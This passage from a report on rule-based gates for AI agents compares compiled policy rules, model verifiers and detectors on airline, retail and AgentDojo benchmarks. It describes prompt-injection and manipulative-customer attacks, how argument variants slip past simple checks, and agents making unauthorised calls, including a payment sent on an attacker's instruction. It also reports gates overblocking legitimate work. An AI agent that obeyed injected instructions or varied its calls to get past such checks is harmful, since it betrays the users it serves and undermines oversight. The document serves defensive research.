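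An allow-or-deny engine has the same weakness, since each search is acceptable by itself. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, refusing searches that match very few records, or limiting the number of related searches, but tested none of these. A Dogwood rule could impose that limit within a session.

### From a written policy to a working gate

In the Redpanda study, the rules were ready before the agents started. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, also tested how to get from a company's written policy to rules that work. Their compiler has four steps:

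1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to conditions from a fixed list, such as "the user has confirmed", and to the tools it covers. It does this five times.
3. A program checks each proposed rule against the list of tools, and repairs or rejects faulty ones.
4. The compiler keeps the rules that most of the five attempts produced.

The third step catches rules that look sensible but can't work. One retail policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look customers up, until the agent had identified the customer. This would have stalled every conversation. The program detected that only the two lookup tools could satisfy the rule, and exempted them.

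For an airline's policy, the model proposed 79 rules. The program found faults in 29 of them, and 10 rules remained after it merged duplicates. In a separate trial with all the checks turned off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules could never work.

A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades on them. The compiled rule blocked both. To find rules that block too much, the researchers replay recorded conversations and count the calls each rule would refuse in those that ended well. In a telecoms example, one rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. An AgentCore customer could look for the same problem in log-only mode.

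### Results on airline tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the ten airline rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. An open model with 26 billion parameters attempted 50 tasks five times each, for 250 conversations. The conversations were live, so the agent could try something else after a refusal, whereas Mondl and colleagues had only replayed recorded runs.

| Measure | No gate | Gate |
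|---|---|---|
| Calls to tools that change records | 353 | 116 |
| Calls among these that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Conversations in which the task succeeded | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Successful conversations without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted violations with a separate set of 16 hand-written rules rather than with the gate itself. The count depends partly on how one interprets the policy's requirement that the customer confirm a change before it is made. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rate without the gate falls to 36.8%, while the rate with it stays at 2.6%.

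Here the agent completed no less work with the gate. A forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's records in the wrong state, which the benchmark counts as a failed task, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to recover. The 8-point rise in task success could be due to chance, but the 15-point rise in successes without a violation is statistically significant.

On retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of record-changing calls, while task success fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%. More than half of the remaining violations involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

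A few rules can account for most of a gate's refusals or most of its effect on task success. The confirmation rule accounted for 61% of the gate's 226 refusals on the airline tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an earlier gate with four hand-written checks. Yu and colleagues report that it raised another model's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. One check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, produced most of that gain.

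The confirmation rule wouldn't work unchanged in AgentCore, because it depends on the customer's messages, which AgentCore's engine doesn't receive. It would need a confirmation tool, like the approval tool in the Dogwood rule for share sales. The NOMOS code is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the published rules but can't rerun the compiler.

### Fixed rules against a model that reads the conversation

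Yu and colleagues also compared their gate with a language-model verifier, which reads the conversation and approves or refuses each change. They built the verifier from the published description of a system called PolicyGuard.

| Measure | NOMOS gate | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Model calls for checking, over 250 conversations | 0 | 347 |

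The verifier took 74% longer, with about the same task success. A conversation without any check took 20.1 seconds, so the fixed rules added little time.

A verifier should have an advantage when a customer is manipulative, because the evidence may be only in the conversation. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, tested this with simulated customers who told plausible stories and kept pressing after a refusal. One wanted a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. The researchers tried six models as the retailer's agent, with either fixed rules or their own version of PolicyGuard. These are the averages:

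| Measure | No check | Fixed rules | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that made the agent fail | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Combined score for refusals and legitimate work | 54.7% | 63.3% | 56.8% |

An agent earns credit on the combined score for refusing an attack only to the extent that it also completes similar legitimate tasks. The verifier stopped slightly more attacks but raised this score much less, and lowered it for two of the six models.

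Under both checks, agents failed in about 30% of attacks, including cases where the agent resisted the attack but didn't complete the legitimate part of the request. Fixed rules also missed violations that were visible only in the conversation. For example, they allowed a password-reset link because it went to a verified address, although what the customer had said made the reset improper.

### How much the rules need to check

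The type of rule can matter as much as having a gate. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared several types on 13 tasks, using two small open models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model faced 156 attacks under each defence:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B / 7B | Legitimate tasks completed, 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
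| None | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Careful checks on arguments | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Permissions limited to the user's task | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% |
| Marked untrusted text and a model detector | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |

Most attacks on the larger model still succeeded when the rules only listed permitted tools, which is roughly what Google's access rules do. Rules that checked tool-call arguments, as Cedar can, stopped far more attacks. The strictest rules limited each run to what the user's request needed, such as sending email to one named person. The attacks that still succeeded under these rules put false information in a report that the agent was allowed to write.

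The smaller model completed more legitimate tasks with a gate than without one. Even without an attack, this model made unauthorised calls in 40% of runs, and the gate blocked them.

In the last row, a detector used with the larger model stopped every attack without any loss of legitimate work, which complicates the case for fixed rules. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could study the detector might find a way past it. Aljumaily and colleagues explored such attackers mainly in simulations, whose results depend on assumptions about how models behave.

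An attacker can also get past argument checks by varying the call, as in the earlier examples of email addresses and host names. The researchers wrote 33 such variants that would achieve the attacker's goal. Simple argument checks would have admitted 18 of them, careful checks 6, and the task-limited rules 1.

### When legitimate work looks like an attack

Of these experiments, the NOMOS tests on AgentDojo showed the most lost work. AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the documents and messages an agent reads. It has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each of its four settings, already knowing what the attacks were.

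| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without / with gate | Legitimate tasks completed, without / with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% / 0.0% | 79.2% / 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% / 3.6% | 75.0% / 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% / 0.0% | 87.5% / 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% / 0.0% | 90.5% / 14.3% |

In all four settings, the main rule lets the agent act only on targets the user has named, though in banking it also accepts anyone the user has paid or received money from before. This works for payments, because people usually say whom they want to pay, but not for Slack, where a user might ask for a summary of an article a colleague posted. The agent then has to open a link it found in a message. An injected instruction would also tell it to do that, and the rule blocks both because it can't distinguish them.

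If one task in 100 contained an attack, then at the rates in the table the gate would stop about 7 successful attacks in 1,000 Slack tasks and lose about 750 legitimate tasks, or more than 100 for each attack stopped. In 1,000 banking tasks, it would stop about 5 attacks and lose about 80 legitimate tasks, or fewer than 20 for each attack stopped. The banking loss is uncertain because the test had only 16 user tasks. If attacks were ten times rarer, the gate would lose about ten times as many legitimate tasks for each attack it stopped. That might still be worthwhile for large bank transfers, but probably not for article summaries.

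A looser rule blocks less legitimate work but allows more unwanted tool calls. Because the banking rule accepts previous payees, the agent sent money to one of them on an attacker's instructions in 8 of 288 attacked runs. The attacker received nothing, so the benchmark recorded no successful attack, but the agent still made a payment the customer hadn't asked for. Dogwood's lookup rule involves a similar compromise.
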